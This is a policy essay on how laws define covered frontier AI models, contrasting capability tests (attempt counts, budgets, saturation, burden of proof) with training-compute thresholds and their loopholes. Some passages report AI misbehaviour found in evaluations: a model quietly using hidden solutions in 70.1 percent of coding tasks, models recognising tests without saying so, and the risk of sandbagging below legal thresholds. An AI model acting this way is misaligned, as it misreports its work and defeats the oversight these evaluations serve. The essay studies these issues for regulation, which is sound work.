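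Newer models tend to make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. A regulator who set a budget in 2026 and never changed it would probably underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

Scores also depend on whether the model gets feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, repeated submissions added 25.2 points, compared with only 9.3 without that feedback. Which condition is more realistic depends on the attack. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out immediately whether an exploit worked, but someone following a biological protocol may have to wait for weeks and still not know which step went wrong.

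More effort does not always improve a model's results. Wallace and colleagues had copies of their biology model answer the same question independently and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose with the money spent on each task, though by very different amounts for different models. On a test of defensive security work, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results. A budget that is generous for one test or model may therefore be too small for another.

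McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets. Results at a high budget show what a well-funded group could do, while those at a low budget show what almost anyone could do. A legislature that worries mainly about lone novices could reasonably choose a lower budget than one that worries about foreign intelligence services, and their laws would then cover different models.

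### One attempt or ten

Testers also choose how many attempts a model gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success if p = 1% | Chance of at least one success if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 7 | 7% | 52% |
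| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |

Suppose a law covers any model that succeeds on a test at least half the time. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt is far below that threshold if the test allows one attempt, but above it if the test allows seven or more. With ten attempts, the same model reaches 65 percent.

The rule for counting successes can matter just as much. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, which excludes a single lucky success. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each run has a 41 percent chance of solving it at least once in five runs, but only an 8 percent chance of solving it at least twice.

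The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often untrue when the success rate is an average across many tasks. If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, its average is also 10 percent, but ten attempts at each task don't raise its score. Testers have to run the repeated attempts to find out how much they help.

How many times a real attacker could try depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the scores they had that their model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-resourced attacker privately searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. Hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

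An attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt. An attacker can tell whether an exploit works by running it, but a novice with ten laboratory plans may not know which one is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer instead of its best one, scores fell on most of the tests where the model received no feedback. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best of many answers is therefore easier to defend for cyberattacks than for biology.

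### Small samples and split panels

Suppose that a test has 20 independent tasks and a model solves eight of them, or 40 percent. The legal line is again 50 percent. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 61 percent, so the model's true success rate could easily be on either side of the line. The finding then depends on who has to prove what:

- If the law uses the best estimate, the model is not covered, because 40 is below 50.
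- If the government must show that the model is above the line, it is not covered either, because the interval starts at 22.
- If the developer must show that the model is below the line, it is covered, because the interval goes up to 61.

With 200 tasks and 80 successes, the interval shrinks to about 33 to 47 percent, and all three rules give the same answer. But good tasks take experts a long time to write, and dangerous ones have to stay secret, so real tests are often small. The FrontierMath set that McFadyen and colleagues used had only 12 problems, each worth about eight percentage points. Repeating the same few tasks does not solve this, because it shows how reliably a model does those tasks but very little about how it would do on others.

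Expert panels are even smaller. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0, meaning nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search, to 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry specialists rated it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it a 0. The average of the three ratings is 2 and the median is 3. If the legal threshold were 3, the model would reach it by the median but fall below it by the average.

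### From scores to a finding

Developers rarely apply a fixed formula. OpenAI's policy treats a model as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the version with further training had not reached that level. That version had beaten the experts on one test and fallen short on another, so the group had to weigh the two results.

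Anthropic had a similar problem with one of its tests for CB-2. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included a specialist in plant diseases scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

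These results suggest that the model had made up for much of the missing expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. But the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had not pointed out, which suggests that they were still needed. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. That conclusion is reasonable, but another panel could have reached the opposite one from the same five plans.

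### When a test stops measuring

A test is saturated when the models that testers want to compare all score near its top. A low score is still informative, since a model that fails an easy test probably can't carry out a hard attack, but a high score is much less informative. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with a risk threshold for manipulation. Because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets, Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. Under a statute based only on the score, the model would have crossed the threshold.

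When tests are saturated, someone has to judge a model without them. In July 2026, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". That is a harsh description of expert judgement, but outsiders cannot repeat a judgement as they could a test.

Scores also rise when a test's answers are online, because a model may have seen them in training or may look them up during the test. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser for its hacking puzzles, so the testers blocked every site they could find that carried solutions, as well as any page containing an answer. For a biology test, Wallace and colleagues had scientists with doctorates write down procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online. This produced 52 usable procedures, so even a modest test can need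 a lot of expert work.

Current models readily use leaked answers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks with the solution hidden elsewhere in the files, and in 70.1 percent of cases it used the solution without telling the user. The test measured honesty, not hazardous capability, but it means that testers cannot assume a correct answer is the model's own work. Keeping questions secret reduces the problem but makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

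### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test is poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic stated that the model could often make this distinction, even when it did not say so. The blogger agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much.

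By September, Anthropic was using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain-language descriptions. In one long simulated conversation, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 gave emotional support to a user who had become dependent on it. Neither of them mentioned graders, but the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise. In other cases, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

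The main worry with capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A model that sandbags could test below a legal threshold and still have the capability later. Anthropic checked 500 transcripts from its biology tests and 300 from its cyber tests, and a grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. This is fairly good evidence that the model was not openly planning to fail. It is weaker evidence against underperformance that leaves no trace in the text, because the audit covered only transcripts, and the internal descriptions had already shown that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in writing.

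Refusal is a more common cause of low scores than sandbagging, and testers can usually see it. Sandbagging would be harder to detect because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one. Further training offers a partial check. If a short period of training on similar tasks sharply raises the score, the earlier result probably understated the model's ability.

### Why developers "cannot rule out" a capability

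Failed attempts can't prove that a model is unable to do a task, although a single success proves that it can. If a model fails all 30 of its attempts, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its chance of success per attempt is probably below 9.5 percent, because a model with a 9.5 percent chance would still fail all 30 about one time in 20. At 9.5 percent, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 63 percent of the time. The result also applies only to the model version, tools and budget used in the test, and somebody may find a better set-up soon afterwards.

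Companies have adapted their rules to the difficulty of determining whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic applies stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold.

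The problem has grown since then, and it extends beyond weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company also changed its general approach that month. Its new policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic later wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passed CB-1, and treated the model as if it did.

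A test for a hazardous capability can result in "yes", "no" or "we cannot rule it out", and a capability-based law has to specify what happens in the third case. If the law covers only models shown to have reached the threshold, a developer can stay outside it by testing badly or not at all. Covering every model whose developer can't rule the capability out gives developers a reason to test well, because good evidence can free them from the duties. SB 1047's early exemption worked this way.

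A drawback of the stricter rule is that, as tests saturate, developers will be unable to rule out hazardous capabilities in more and more models, including some that would be of little use to an attacker. If this went far enough, every model would count as hazardous, as Pliny described, but because the tests are weak and not because the models are equally dangerous. Harder tests would reduce the problem, as would comparisons with models that have already qualified, which SB 1047's April text allowed.

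### Who writes the test

Suppose a statute covers any model "able to significantly help a novice make a biological weapon" but doesn't specify a test. One laboratory tests the released version of gpt-oss on long-form questions and records a zero. Another removes the refusals, trains the model further, and records a score above the experts' level. Both have followed the statute, so the legislature has let whoever designs the test decide which models the law covers.

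At present the developer often chooses the test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company got less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. The policies often set thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable conditions for them, which makes the thresholds hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues also note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

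*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes the most direct objection to relying on such tests in law. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, Khan reviews a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI on 2 June 2026, that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan objects that even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities "lack agreed evaluation methods", and that the framework leaves CAISI to develop methods later with the companies whose models it will evaluate. Khan argues that even a neutral law is in effect an industry regime if the industry writes the benchmarks.

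Khan is right that the methods are not agreed, but AISI and CAISI already test models from several developers, and AISI has ranked them on the same simulated networks. There is still no agreement on the remaining choices, such as the version, the budget, the number of attempts and the score that should count as crossing a line. Khan's objection is stronger for AI that speeds up its own development, because researchers do not yet have an accepted way to measure that. The framework would have CAISI measure it too.

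The usual reply is that a standards body can supply the methods and keep them up to date. OpenAI's framework gives this job to CAISI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors of AI companies, like the one for auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could change them at the pace of the private sector. The paper also proposes that every audit finding list its assumptions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. A finding that a model lacks a capability could then lapse when someone publishes a better way to elicit it.

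Khan accepts that such a body would need the companies' expertise, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. Binding rules would also need public consultation, which makes it harder for companies to capture the process. But consultation takes time, and the tests may be saturated before it ends. As a warning, Khan cites a 2022 cybersecurity law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents count.

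Independence from the companies is not enough either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a June 2026 executive order for letting the same official set a classified standard and decide which models meet it.

A legislature can decide for itself which attackers it is worried about, whether safeguards count, how much further training to allow for, and who has to prove what when the evidence is unclear. These are policy questions, and the answers should last for years. The tasks, budgets and passing scores go out of date much faster, so it makes sense for a technical body to set and revise them. If the law takes effect before that body has published its first test, the law will also need another threshold to use until then.

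## Training compute as a substitute for measured capability

Lawmakers who want a threshold before there is an agreed test of capability have mostly used training compute. It is easy to work with, but it measures what goes into a model and is only a guide to what the model can do. It has become a much less reliable guide since President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023.

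### What a legal line needs

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions so that it keeps applying to models and developers at the frontier. The department must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply early, ideally before training, and that outsiders can check.

Training compute does well on all three criteria. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, that the calculation takes little effort, and that the company supplying the chips can confirm how much they were used without learning how the model works. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold automatically exempts universities and small companies.

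Capability tests are a much worse way to define covered models than training compute. A developer would learn only after training that it should have been guarding the weights from the start. Test results also depend on the version, the budget and the number of attempts. Outsiders can repeat the test only if the developer gives them access or publishes the weights.

### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

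Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25.

An outsider can get a similar figure from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its full advertised speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The example model would therefore need at least 190,000 chip-weeks, or 19,000 chips for ten weeks. A cloud company would easily notice a customer of that size.

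The calculation is harder for a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and Tsinghua University, describes an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time. Its base model trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The formula should use the active parameters, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU line. Using all 744 billion would give 1.3 × 10^26, above even the American line. A statute or its guidance has to specify how to count training compute, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method.

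Outside estimates are also rough when developers keep their figures private. Epoch AI has listed 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, but rated its estimate as "high-precision" for only nine of them. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4, just below that threshold. Epoch AI still put the model at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much. A regulator who can demand training records would not have to rely on such estimates.

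### From compute to ability, and from ability to hazard

The case for using compute as a proxy is that more compute makes a model more capable in general, and that a more capable model contains more dangerous knowledge.

There is good evidence that models trained with more compute generally perform better. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reviews research on "scaling laws", which relate compute to a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. This error falls quite smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters together. Performance on particular tasks also rises, but less predictably. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

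Epoch AI tested the connection in reverse, by estimating models' training compute from their benchmark scores. For held-out models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90 percent interval, 1.1 to 5.0). That error is modest for a quantity that varies by many powers of ten, but it matters more near a legal threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, so a model under the EU threshold performed like one above it. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and did not use the method for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps.

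The evidence for the second step is more indirect. Carlini and colleagues attributed Mythos's hacking ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. *GLM-5.3* similarly reports that the cyber ability of its model, a later one in the GLM series, grew faster than the developers expected as they extended its post-training. General ability is a reasonable way to tell a strong model from a weak one, but a poor way to rank two strong ones by hazard. GLM-5.3 and a competitor, Kimi K3, were almost tied on a test of command-line work, at 88.2 and 88.3, but with two hours per flaw, GLM-5.3 exploited 105 of 869 software flaws and Kimi K3 only 36. GLM-5.3's developer was testing its own model against a competitor's, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap is large.

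Comparing models from different years causes more trouble. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

| Model | First released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
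| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of the compute. The EU's compute threshold covers GPT-4, which is obsolete, but not Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 also did about as well as Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used roughly 86 times as much compute. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is ten times too high, it still used more than eight times as much.

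### Better algorithms

This is partly because developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. GLM-5's developers, for example, adopted a technique that reduces the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in long texts. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models despite training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

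Suppose that some dangerous capability costs 10^26 FLOP today and needs a third as much each year. After t years it costs 10^26 / 3^t:

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A developer can get below the American compute threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's after about 25 months. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months instead, getting below the EU threshold takes 30 months. The nine-month estimate predates the models of 2025 and 2026, so the current rate could be quite different. At any of these rates, this can happen without anyone trying to evade the law.

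### Starting from an existing model

A developer can also save compute by building on an existing model. In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so it benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and related methods can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would require 9 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might then need only 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. If the teacher generates training text for the student, the AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate it, but Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether a teacher below the threshold adds anything to the student's total. New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered some distilled models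 until an amendment of March 2026 removed the provision.

Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20 to 76 percent compared with training from scratch. A model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch would then need between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26.

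The simplest form of reuse is further training. SB 53 adds the compute from each run together, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later given another 3 × 10^25 crosses 10^26, even though neither run does alone. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training because the research on scaling laws is about pre-training, later training usually uses only about 1 percent as much compute (14 percent in the largest case they knew of for a language model), and developers fine-tune the same model so often that constant recounting would be impractical. But they acknowledged that post-training improvements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

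GLM-5.3 is a difficult case for this recommendation. It has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and its developers attribute every gain to post-training. On ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's V8 component, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. On the larger set of 869 flaws, GLM-5.2 exploited 29 within two hours and GLM-5.3 exploited 105. If the law counts only pre-training, the two models have the same compute.

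Counting post-training compute would bring GLM-5.3's total to 10^26 FLOP only if post-training used more than ten times as much compute as pre-training. This assumes that its base model took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as GLM-5's did, because the two models are about the same size.

### More computing at the time of use

Training compute also excludes the computation a finished model uses to reason longer or make repeated attempts, which can improve its results. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less in training. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less in training.

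By the first of these estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes match one trained with 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses the same two figures to argue that legal thresholds miss a class of capable systems.

The user pays for the extra computation with every answer. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one with 1,000 times the computation costs a dollar, so a company with millions of customers would rather train a better model. An attacker who needs only one working exploit can afford a few thousand dollars, which makes this exception more worrying for attacks than for ordinary commercial use.

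A legislature can't easily fix the problem by adding this computation to the total. The developer doesn't know before training how long users will run the model, so a definition that counted this computation would fail SB 53's first criterion.

### Biological models and filtered data

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They may be very good at a narrow biological task even if they are no use for writing an email, so a threshold based on general ability is wrong for them. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on such data, a thousandth of its general threshold. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for biological models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none that developers had publicly disclosed.

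Lowering SB 53's compute threshold would not bring specialised models under the law because, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain, it covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. Governor Newsom had criticised the same gap when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so.

Compute can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained with about as much compute as the unfiltered one but had much less knowledge of biological threats. Epoch AI's 33 models include three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, and the ability to generate video is not evidence of skill in virology.

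### How many models are above each line

At the end of 2024, about 20 known models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and none with more than 10^26, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, who used Epoch AI's data. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26.

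Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will have passed 10^26:

| By the start of | Conservative scenario | Median scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, and the number of notable models grows by 18 percent a year. The conservative scenario assumes that investment levels off once companies finish the computing clusters already under construction. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so a law that counts each version separately would cover more models.

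*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower compute threshold by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

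A regulator could probably cope with 30 covered models. If 235 were covered, most would be well behind the leaders, and the staff who should be examining the newest models would also have a lot of paperwork for the others. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* calls the burden on harmless models a "compliance tax". SB 53's revenue condition reduces the number of companies with the heaviest duties, but not the number of models each of those companies has above the compute threshold.

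### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Models below the compute threshold are improving as more models cross it. Researchers estimate how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with closed models by finding when closed models had the same scores. The figures below come from AISI and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research.

| Published | Source | What it measures | Lag |
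|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattack ability | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyberattack ability | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in cyberattack ability is longer than the lag in general ability, which is another reason not to equate the two. The cyberattack lag had also been shrinking, at least until the summer. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate uses different tests, so it does not necessarily mean that the lag has grown again.

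Even a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability, since the leading models sometimes improve very quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden improvement seen in Mythos Preview.

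GLM-5.3 has since come closer to Mythos Preview. It produced 105 exploits, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6 in the tests that Cheng and colleagues reported, although the sets of flaws and the testing conditions were not identical. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

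### How long a fixed line lasts

Suppose a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is the first to show a dangerous hacking ability. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model will have the same ability four to seven months later. If that model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the 10^26 threshold will no longer separate models that have the ability from models that don't.

GLM-5 shows that the second condition is realistic. It came out less than three months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its developers found the two comparable on average across eight benchmarks. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5 about 3 points behind. Training GLM-5's base model probably took less than a tenth of the American compute threshold.

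Even then, the compute threshold remains useful because it separates the leading models from small and old ones and covers the companies most likely to reach a new capability first. If those companies have to report what they find, hospitals and software makers get a few months' warning. That is a smaller benefit than keeping every dangerous model under legal duties, but it could be important.

A legislature that wants to cover a fixed level of ability has to lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, while one that wants to cover only the leading models has to raise it as those models use more compute. Starting from 10^26, the hypothetical threefold annual fall gives a threshold of 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, while Epoch AI's 4.6-fold annual growth gives 2.1 × 10^27, almost 200 times higher. The lower threshold suits a legislature whose baseline is no AI, and the higher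 one suits a legislature whose baseline is what is already available. Heim and Koessler recognise reasons to move the threshold in either direction and conclude that the right direction is not obvious.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capability and an even cruder one for its risk. They propose that when a model exceeds a compute threshold, it should come to the regulator's attention and its developer should have to test it. The test results and other evidence would then determine which protections the model needs. If a regulator requires precautions on the basis of compute alone, they think the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

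Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much of a model's ability comes from how people use it. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Hooker as saying that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to training compute.

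Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises some relevant challenges but misdescribes what existing laws use the thresholds for. They are right that a first filter can be crude, but their defence works much better when the filter catches a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. The developer of a harmless model loses some time and money on tests that can show it is harmless, whereas nobody has a duty to run the tests that would reveal a missed dangerous model. The models of 2026 have made such misses much more likely than they were in 2024, which makes Hooker's argument correspondingly stronger.

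Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker and less risky model. That is true if other factors stay the same, but the loopholes Pistillo and Villalobos describe change those factors. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that some developers might stop training just below the threshold and release a model with more errors than necessary, which would defeat the purpose of a safety law.

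Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but fix them. They recommend that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant improvement in general performance, of about 2 percent, at around that level. They also want regulators to account for the compute that developers save by reusing or expanding a model, and for models that use a lot of compute when they are run.

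These repairs would close gaps, but they would lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive. An expanded model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to one trained from scratch with 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP if expansion saved 20 percent of the compute, or 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP if it saved 76 percent. The first figure is below the American threshold and the second is more than twice the threshold. To choose between them, somebody has to estimate how capable the model is compared with one trained from scratch, and the compute threshold was supposed to make that measurement unnecessary.

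## How laws define the models they cover

Most laws define covered models by training compute and company size. Legislators have usually addressed capability in a presumption that a developer can challenge, in the duties of covered developers, or in the definition of the harm the law is meant to prevent. The main recent exception is Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which relies on government testing. Where a law addresses capability determines who has to measure a model's abilities and what happens when the result is unclear.

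### Executive Order 14110 and its interim threshold

Executive Order 14110 of 2023 defined the models it covered partly by their capabilities. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order's main definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

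The order did not define a high level of performance or name a test for it. It told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duties and update them regularly. Until then, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models, regardless of capability. A developer that trained a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^25 operations did not have to report it, even if the model was highly capable in virology.

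President Trump revoked the order before the department finished its own definition, so the interim threshold was the only one that applied. Legislators in California, New York and Congress have since used the same figure, 10^26.

### SB 1047's changing tests

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it met either of two tests. The first was whether its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations. The second was whether it used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test concerned general ability, unlike the bill's wording on hazardous capabilities. A developer could apply it before training because it depended on expected performance.

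The alternative test would very likely have covered Kimi K2.5, which performs about as well as Grok 4 despite using only about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. But the test compared models with one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody is known to have finished such a model that year. Developers would have had to estimate how well a hypothetical model would have performed. The test would have been clearer if it had named an actual model and its scores.

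Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the legislature replaced the performance test with a minimum cost. Until 2027, the final version covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

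The performance test had extended the bill to capable models that used little compute. The cost test narrowed it by excluding models that used a lot of compute but were cheap to train. The cost test made no difference at first, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024, but computing gets cheaper. If a training run costs $150 million and prices fall by 30 percent a year, the same run costs $105 million a year later and about $74 million the year after that. At that point, the bill would no longer have covered a new model trained in the same way, even if it was just as useful to an attacker.

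From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts. The agency therefore couldn't have extended coverage to an efficient model like Kimi K2.5. If 10^26 operations cost $150 million, training that model would have cost about $9 million, far below the dollar minimum.

### The European Union's rebuttable presumption

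The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models by capability and treats training compute as evidence of it. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

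This is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the law assumes it is true until the affected party shows otherwise. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays covered.

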